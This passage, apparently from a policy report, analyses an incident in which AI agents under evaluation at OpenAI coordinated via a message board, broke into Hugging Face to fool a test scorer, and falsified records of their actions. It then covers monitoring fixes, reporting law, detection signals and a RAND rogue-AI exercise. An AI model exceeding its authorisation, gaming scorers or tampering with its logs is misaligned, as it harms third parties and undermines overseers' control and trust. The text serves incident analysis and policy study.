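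If Hugging Face already had that address on 17 July, one question from either side could have settled the matter three days earlier. But OpenAI had called as a possible victim and had no apparent reason to ask whether its own agents were the attackers. If victims had an agreed way to ask every major developer whether an attack came from its systems, finding the source would not depend on one company happening to ask the right question.

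Not knowing who is behind an attack is dangerous in itself. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For several days in July, Hugging Face could not say where its attacker came from. If it had wrongly blamed a foreign government, the real agents would have kept running at OpenAI while attention was on that government.

### Where the time went

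The delays overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| From | To | Delay | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first message | About 26 May: a team notices | About 14 days | No signal had reached staff |
| About 26 May: a team notices | 20 July: OpenAI makes the link | About 55 days | Staff saw the signal, but it did not reach the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June: alert | 20 July: OpenAI makes the link | 23 days | Responders traced the signal but did not understand its importance |
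| 11 July, 16:07: first commands run at Hugging Face | 20 July: OpenAI makes the link | About 9 days | No alert at OpenAI for nearly eight days; from 13 July, each company held half the evidence |
| 19 July, 12:03: alert | 19 July, 17:37: first runs stopped | 5 hours 34 minutes | Agents gained further access while people investigated |
| 19 July, 17:37: first runs stopped | 29 July: last reported checkpoint stopped | About 10 days | The first check missed a running copy |

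Shortening the last part of the nine-day delay would not have protected Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out by the time it went public. But faster communication would have helped OpenAI. If the two companies had made the connection on 17 July, OpenAI could have halted the runs two days before agents took over its research cluster.

To prevent the break-in, staff would probably have had to do more than stop one run on 27 June, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched in July. They would also have had to find out why supposedly separate agents were communicating, and hold back similar tests until they knew. The best opportunity came on 5 July, when the shared service was already offline and responders knew that agents had taken control of it. Waiting longer would have delayed some of OpenAI's research. The leaders did not have information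 that their colleagues had known since May.

OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses the stronger "should have".

This failure differs from the ones that game theory describes, in which a developer in a race weighs the gain from continuing against a known risk. The OpenAI leaders who let the tests resume lacked the evidence to judge the risk. Commercial pressure may have made staff more willing to restart, but nothing in the published account suggests that anyone understood the danger and chose profit over safety. Better incentives alone would not have led anyone to report the message board.

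After OpenAI recognised the problem, it took several more days to stop the research model. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload involving that family of research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model and restricted access to it. The next day it found and stopped one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family. That checkpoint had received little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it sooner.

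OpenAI controlled all the computers these copies were on, and no outside party interfered. Even so, ten days passed between the first stop and the last reported one. A check across several companies would be harder because no one would start with a full list of what was running.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of the evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found during six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They examined roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

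They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and agents agreed on words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other's work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but could produce information for the others. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

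The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents did it. Hugging Face had concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI had initially said much the same. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, the agents expected the scorer also to check whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way, which did not work for many tasks. They went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer operated so they could fool it.

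OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the break-in gained the agents nothing. Impossible tasks were a major cause of the break-in. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating, and that it had become more common as training went on.

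The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking another company was outside their task, and a few withdrew for that reason. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over whether it had permission, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board. The agent treated that message as permission, although nobody at OpenAI had given any.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the incident and its planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at the last week of that period. The independent findings therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of who knew about the message board or why the tests continued. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser.

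OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that their work might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The amount of material was a more basic difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also falsified parts of the record of its own actions,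 though all the cases the investigators found were small tests. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are good estimates rather than exact counts.

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) consider these limits more frightening than the findings. If three specialists with six days and generous computing power could not read the evidence themselves, a person on call at the weekend cannot either. That person needs a tool that picks out the few lines that matter, and a rule for what to do when the tool's output is unclear.

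### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Before July, they covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI now requires them for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

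The company has also changed how it responds to alerts. The system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it.

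If both 30-minute limits hold, staff should pause the activity within about an hour of detecting it. On 19 July it took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. But the rule depends on what staff count as a false alert. On 27 June they knew the scanning was real and came from a test of hacking ability. Someone in the same position today might call the alert false because the agents appeared to be doing their job, or pause the run because the agents were doing it in the wrong place.

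OpenAI is therefore writing more specific triggers for escalation, including attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The signs staff saw in May and June would fall under both. The revised response plan will also specify which teams must take part, who may pause or end an activity, who decides about notifying outside parties, and who approves a restart. Of these changes, naming someone to approve restarts most directly addresses the decision of 7 July, provided that person hears from the researchers as well as the security team.

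In August, OpenAI was still building a way to halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task, so that responders would not have to find every run separately. It was also working on a system to end an evaluation if the people paged did not answer, and it eventually wants shutdown for severe cases to be fully automatic. An automatic stop would have been useful on a Sunday in July, but it would also interrupt legitimate work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

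OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been by 10 July, when agents were already communicating and had internet access. The claim is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that even the agents that tampered with records of their actions showed no sign of disguising their reasoning.

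The claim also calls for caution. OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the review, so the incident was a relatively easy test if the deployed system had the same improvements. A different kind of misconduct might be harder to detect, and the method would be much less useful if future models stopped writing down their plans. An alarm also has to lead to action, and OpenAI had received alerts on 27 June and 5 July without preventing the break-in. A day's warning would have been ample under the new rule, but OpenAI could have wasted it under the old procedures.

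The incident led OpenAI to pause some of its training. It also led Alabama's attorney general to send the company a subpoena (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). European rules may not cover the research model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's review found more victims. By late September, the company had notified dozens of outside parties about unwanted activity by its models, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In some cases the models may have bypassed security controls, and in others they had posted material on websites that someone had to clean up. Hugging Face remained the most severe case, and the review was still going on. Detecting these smaller incidents depended on OpenAI checking its own old records, and the affected organisations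 had to wait for OpenAI to tell them.

### Ordinary security failure or new kind of threat?

Many security specialists saw familiar problems in the incident. A panel at SANS, a security training organisation, disagreed about how much the incident changed, but one of its main conclusions was that "nothing in the attack was new, and that is the warning." noze argues that the most solid lesson is about ordinary security mistakes, not AI. The attack became serious largely because of such mistakes at Hugging Face, such as an account that had received far too much access through a configuration error. Human attackers could do the same damage to another company that made the same mistakes.

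OpenAI made ordinary mistakes too. It gave many agents the same credentials for a shared service, left its reasoning monitors off, and restarted before it understood what had happened. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls the episode "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure", in addition to failures in the model's behaviour and in the infrastructure.

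Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that describing the incident as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point, though it lists further reasons for treating it as unremarkable: OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards, models had cheated on tests for years, and their hacking skills were already known. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences.

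Schneier compares the OpenAI incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. He asks how they differ, since both were experiments that escaped from a laboratory. One difference is that the worm followed instructions its author had written, whereas the agents chose Hugging Face as a target, divided up the work and changed their methods when something failed. No human had planned the attack, so investigators could not learn its purpose by asking the people who ran the test.

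Tighter access, separate credentials and monitoring of the tests would probably have prevented most of the damage, and security teams knew how to do all of this before 2026. This is the strongest argument that the incident was an ordinary security failure. These measures are still useful against AI agents, and the agents' speed makes them more urgent.

Treating the incident as an ordinary break-in led OpenAI to an inadequate response. On 5 July responders took the usual steps of closing the hole, cancelling the stolen credentials and rebuilding the damaged system. This might have worked against an outside intruder, but the intruders were models in the company's own tests, and OpenAI restarted those tests two days later. OpenAI's September account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, acknowledges that the company first understood the incident primarily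 as a security issue, and only later as the result of models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. To recognise the misalignment in early July, responders would have needed help from the people who had trained the models and seen how they behaved.

The incident was far from a catastrophe. It meets broad definitions of loss of control, because agents acted outside their permissions and changed other people's systems before anyone stopped them. The known damage is much too small to count as more than a "deviation" on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. OpenAI could switch the agents off once it decided to, and it found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer. OpenAI took 23 days to get from the June alert to the right explanation, even though the agents made little effort to hide from its staff.

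## Rules and methods for learning of incidents sooner

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably behind the break-in, and on 21 July it told the public. California and the European Union already had rules about when AI developers must report incidents to the authorities, and New York had passed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American laws probably did not cover this incident, and it is uncertain whether the European rules did.

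### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law uses this term for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property.
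- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

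In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how they can do so. The code is voluntary. OpenAI and Google agreed to it and Meta refused, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The code covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including those that injure nobody.

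| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having reason to believe it happened; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | From learning of the model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
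| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered; large developers also send summaries of any internal risk assessments, normally every three months | Covered, with similar summaries | Covers a model's whole life, but unclear for one never intended for release |
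| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the code itself; the AI Act allows fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Both states can fine developers for failing to report only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

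### Did the July break-in count?

The break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so under the American definition it could count only as deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each part of that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information, although one could say they simply used every means available. The exception for tests of deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy, because the actual harm was so limited.

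Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the outside investigators had published their findings. Those findings leave the question open. Some agents had falsified records of their own actions, but OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

California's Office of Emergency Services was more definite. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told the site that his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in.

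Arnold and Llerena also object to how the definition works. A developer often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has grown. If it does not have to report until it has those answers, the authorities will not hear of an incident while it is still hard to interpret, which is when outside help could be most useful.

The European code fits the break-in better because it covers cyberattacks. Its reporting duties apply throughout a model's life, including before its release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It is still unclear whether they covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, though the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, may have been enough to require a report. But the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins'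 *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. The European Commission also could not enforce the rules until 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### When the clock starts

All three deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, not when it happens. Suppose a model under evaluation breaks into another company's systems on 11 July, and its developer recognises this on 20 July. If the incident qualifies under all three sets of rules, and New York's law is already in force, the deadlines are as follows.

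| Rules | Report due | Time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 23 July | 12 days |
| EU code, for a cyber breach | 25 July | 14 days |
| California | 4 August | 24 days |

Counting from discovery makes more sense than counting from the break-in, because New York's 72 hours would otherwise run out on 14 July, before the developer knew there was anything to report. But it also means that a developer can take nine days or nine months to notice an incident without missing a deadline, and it gives developers a reason to search their old records less carefully.

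Two provisions reduce this problem. In New York, the clock also starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. The European code tells developers to look for incidents in outside sources, including police and media reports. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. A developer running hacking tests that week and following this instruction would have had good reason to check its own logs four days before OpenAI made the connection.

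OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before any of these deadlines, so a report would have helped the authorities only if it contained more than the announcement did. California's form covers only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Under the European code, the developer describes the chain of events and its response in the first report, and submits an analysis of the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident.

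### What the authorities learned and did

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. The summary of events in OpenAI's technical report gives the dates when OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public, but no date for telling an authority. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that no federal rule required OpenAI to tell an authority. They suggest that Congress ask whether OpenAI had internal rules about informing the government and whether it followed them.

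By 23 July the White House was monitoring the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI models, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its materials on the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

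California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but then refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that every major AI laboratory had found similar behaviour.

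If the allegation is right, the state learned of most of these 80 incidents through an investigation that followed a publicly known attack. SB 53 was in force throughout, but it does not require reports of incidents in which nobody is hurt and no serious deception occurs.

### Objections to wider reporting

One objection is that a lower threshold would overwhelm the authorities with minor reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach that involves an AI developer. Arnold and Llerena reply that a short report takes little effort, so the law can require short reports of many incidents and use narrow definitions only for more demanding disclosures. Developers could report routine cases in batches every few months, and regulators could stop requiring reports on a category once they understood it well.

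OpenAI's count suggests that the number of reports would be manageable, since an agency can read 80 short reports from one company. It could not read a report of every unauthorised edit by every coding agent, so the reporting threshold would still need to exclude trivial cases.

Arnold and Llerena would also allow more time to report events like the Hugging Face break-in, so that staff can focus on containing the damage. If reporting quickly would interfere with this work, they suggest sending a brief notice first and the details later. When a threat is still active, the notice is more urgent than the details because it lets other organisations start checking their own systems.

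A second objection is that reporting exposes companies to legal risk, which makes them less candid. Bonta's lawsuit makes this concern more concrete, since the figure of 80 came from OpenAI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep incident reports out of public records, but neither bars the state from using a report against the company that filed it. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports in some cases. Such reports would help a government follow trends but would not help anyone find and stop a particular system.

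Information can also come from employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarter is too long to wait in an emergency. A warning submitted in late May could lawfully reach the directors in late August, more than a month after the July break-in.

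Secrecy also has drawbacks. California will publish anonymised summaries of incidents once a year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028, which is much too slow to warn another developer with the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena argue that states should share more with the federal government, which has the expertise to judge threats to national security. They add that the AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

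### Sharing information between companies

These reporting rules require developers to inform governments, but not to warn a company their model has attacked or other developers whose models might do the same.

Computer security has a more settled practice for reporting software flaws. OpenAI reported the flaw in its package service to the software's maker, JFrog, the day after responders discovered the takeover. It knew whom to tell and what JFrog would need, but it had no equivalent routine for warning others that agents in its tests were attacking the systems around them.

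Developers have some arrangements of their own through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have had an agreement since 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This could help one developer recognise a kind of attack that another has already seen. In July, however, communication was missing between a developer and its victim, so an exchange limited to developers would not have been enough.

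Covino and colleagues propose a wider exchange that would include the major cloud providers, and a standard format for alerts about AI agents. A standard alert from Hugging Face on 13 July, listing the network addresses involved, might have led OpenAI to its own package service a week earlier. They also want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry lasting identifiers that others can verify. These would help with agents that follow the rules, but the agents in July used other people's login details and would presumably have avoided identifying themselves if they could.

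### Looking for signs from outside

Outsiders can also search for dangerous systems without waiting for a developer to report them. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examine how far open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems outside human control. They reviewed the research, interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 signals. Six of these show how much they vary in practicality and usefulness.

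| Signal | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations users have posted in which an AI system defies or manipulates them | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run the most capable models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies appearing on new infrastructure | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
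| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked credentials | High | Medium |
| Non-stop activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

They recommend concentrating on three methods. Analysts can collect conversations posted online. The Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way. Analysts can also combine public records of internet addresses, security certificates and hosting to spot a system that is spreading. Finally, they can compare what an agent tells its operators with what it does.

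Bollinger and colleagues had not tested their methods on a confirmed loss of control, because they knew of none. Their paper appeared on 23 June, 18 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and that break-in offers a rough test. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so watching traffic to outside model providers would probably have missed them. But agents also left traces outside OpenAI's computers. On 26 May, in what OpenAI believes was unrelated activity, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and build a small program there for relaying internet traffic. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files.

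The attack also matched the signal of great skill spent on a trivial goal, since the only customer content the agents accessed was a few datasets apparently related to hacking tests. In hindsight, that choice of target suggested that the attack came from an AI developer's evaluation. But an analyst would have needed Hugging Face's private logs to see which datasets the agents had accessed, and Hugging Face was still working out what had happened when it disclosed the attack.

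False alarms are a serious difficulty. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a million agents are running and ten are out of control. A signal that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,100 is real. If analysts require a second, independent signal with the same error rates, they catch about eight of the ten and get about 100 false alarms. About one alert in 13 is then real, and a team could investigate them all.

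In practice the signals would not be independent. A legitimate security test can look skilled, excessively thorough and inhumanly fast all at once. OpenAI's on-call staff faced much the same problem on 27 June. The value of a second signal therefore depends on whether it can distinguish authorised from unauthorised work, and often only the agent's operator knows what was authorised.

Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information alone will not let anyone spot an escaped system as it happens, or be sure that one exists. Much of the best evidence, such as the logs that AI developers and cloud providers keep, is private. They propose an international monitoring body, independent of developers, that would work with government AI safety institutes to gain access to those records. It would need long-term funding from outside the industry. They want work to begin soon because agents that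 run entirely on their users' own machines leave fewer traces for outsiders to find.

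## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents

Hugging Face shut its attackers out on 13 July 2026, but did not learn until 20 July that they were OpenAI's agents. The company could wait for the answer because the attack on its systems was over and nobody was hurt. A government might face the same uncertainty while an attack was still going on and people were dying.

RAND, an American policy research institute, put that problem to officials and analysts in a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, called "Robot Insurgency".

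### How the exercise worked

The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor led the meeting. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. RAND set the scenario 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that technology and world politics had changed little by then.

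In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies reported similar attacks worldwide but could not say who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew what they were trying to achieve.

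In each turn, a specialist briefed the players, who then had to work out what the events meant for national security, discuss options that their fictional staffs had drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president. At the end they looked back at their advice from the first turn.

RAND held the four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players in each. Current or former US government officials took 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere took the rest. Everyone in the fourth run was a current or former official, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

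Notetakers recorded the discussions. RAND analysts who had watched then compared the notes and listed the questions on which players' decisions had depended, the capabilities players wanted and the plans they thought someone should write. The analysts also included needs that players had only implied. Smith and colleagues do not say how many players favoured each option, so their findings show what came up and in how many runs, but not how strongly a group supported it.

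### Why the response depended on the attacker

In every run, players tried to work out who had launched the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players discussed | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
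| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

Players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while seeking China's close cooperation against an agent operating in both countries. Cooperating would probably require each government to tell the other which of its own networks the agent had entered, and therefore where its defences were weak. Neither would want to reveal that to a country it expected to fight.

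A wrong choice in the first turn would also be hard to reverse in the second. American forces could stand down once the evidence pointed to a rogue AI, but China would have spent the week preparing for an attack, and might suspect that the new explanation was a trick. Meanwhile the agents would have had another week to spread.

Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards disruptive preventive measures. This made it hard to wait for better evidence, even though not knowing who the attacker was gave them a reason to hold back.

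Officials would not need certainty to choose well, however. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, the right choice does no harm, and confronting China by mistake would do four times as much harm as cooperating with it by mistake. Confrontation is then better only if the probability that China is responsible exceeds 80%. At 60%, China is the most likely attacker, but cooperation is still the better choice. The fourfold ratio is invented, and in a real crisis officials would probably argue about it as much as about the evidence. But a committee that considers only who probably launched the attack could choose the wrong response even if it correctly identifies the most likely attacker.

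Players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures would allow containment to begin before the attacker was identified. The term "no-regret" overstates how safe some of them are, because hospitals and banks may depend on a data centre that the government isolates. The players said they did not know how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and society.

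### What counts as knowing the attacker

Knowing that an AI agent carried out an attack does not establish who is responsible for it. Players wanted to be able to determine where the agent came from or who owned it, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it before it knew whose agent it was. If the agents had escaped from a Chinese company, the US government might have had grounds to blame China while also urgently needing its help.

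A state can also use agents that work unsupervised for a while, which makes its operations look more like a loss of control. Experts in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that even short-lived autonomy might create new attribution problems.

In the RAND exercise, the organisers supplied the answer after a week. Hugging Face also waited a week for an answer, even though OpenAI had extensive records and both companies were willing to talk. Getting an answer could take much longer if the governments involved were hostile or the agent had deleted its records.

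Faster attribution might not have been enough either. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as the one in the second turn. If they were right, early attribution would have been useful mainly during the first week, and only if the government had some way to act on it.

### What the players could not do

Players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the attack had infected or might infect, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most at risk. To shut machines down selectively, the government would need to know which ones were in use across the country and be able to reach the companies responsible at short notice. Many of the robots might be imported, so some of those companies could be abroad.

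A shutdown command might also fail on a machine that the attacker already controlled, so some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. In two runs, players raised concerns that putting such switches in many networked products could threaten security and civil rights. Players also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure systems before the agents reached them, but they had no list of those systems and used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead.

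In the second turn they wanted to attack the agents directly but were unsure how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. RAND has examined some worldwide countermeasures of this kind in a separate study.

They also wanted a team that could capture copies of the agents and analyse them quickly. Many players noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so the government might have to rely on AI developers for this. It would also depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.

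All four groups wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, where the two governments could discuss a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the emergency. These aims can conflict, because a military movement meant as a deterrent may look like preparation for an attack. A channel that both sides already trusted would let the United States explain what it was doing.

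Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought the threat might call for a kind of civil defence, in which people would destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed this did not settle it, but both agreed the government would need a plan for communicating with the public.

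In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and wanted plans for continuing to develop it during an attack. Relying on AI for defence would complicate any general order to switch AI systems off. Hugging Face's staff, for example, had used a language model to analyse the July break-in.

### How much four runs can establish

An exercise like this is a good way to find missing plans. If experienced officials cannot say how the government would shut down a class of machines, either no plan exists or the people who would need it do not know about it. A classified plan might exist, but it would be of limited use to a committee that did not know about it.

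The results are not evidence of how likely such an attack is. RAND emphasised loss of control because it could do so much harm, while acknowledging that nobody knows what form it might take. The players' pessimism about the second turn also depends on how far the organisers had decided the agents would spread.

The results also don't reliably predict how real officials would behave. The players had two hours, no staff, and nothing to lose if they were wrong. RAND had written the second turn in advance, so bad advice in the first did not make it worse. Nobody played an AI company or the Chinese government. The players' conclusion that confronting China would rule out later cooperation seems reasonable, but it is therefore their judgement rather than something that happened in the game.

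Four runs are also a small sample, especially because RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between them. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*, drew on ten runs of an exercise about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating Robot Insurgency with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. This would test their main finding better, because if those players still could not agree on a response, something other than attribution would be preventing agreement.

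### Where other exercises agree and differ

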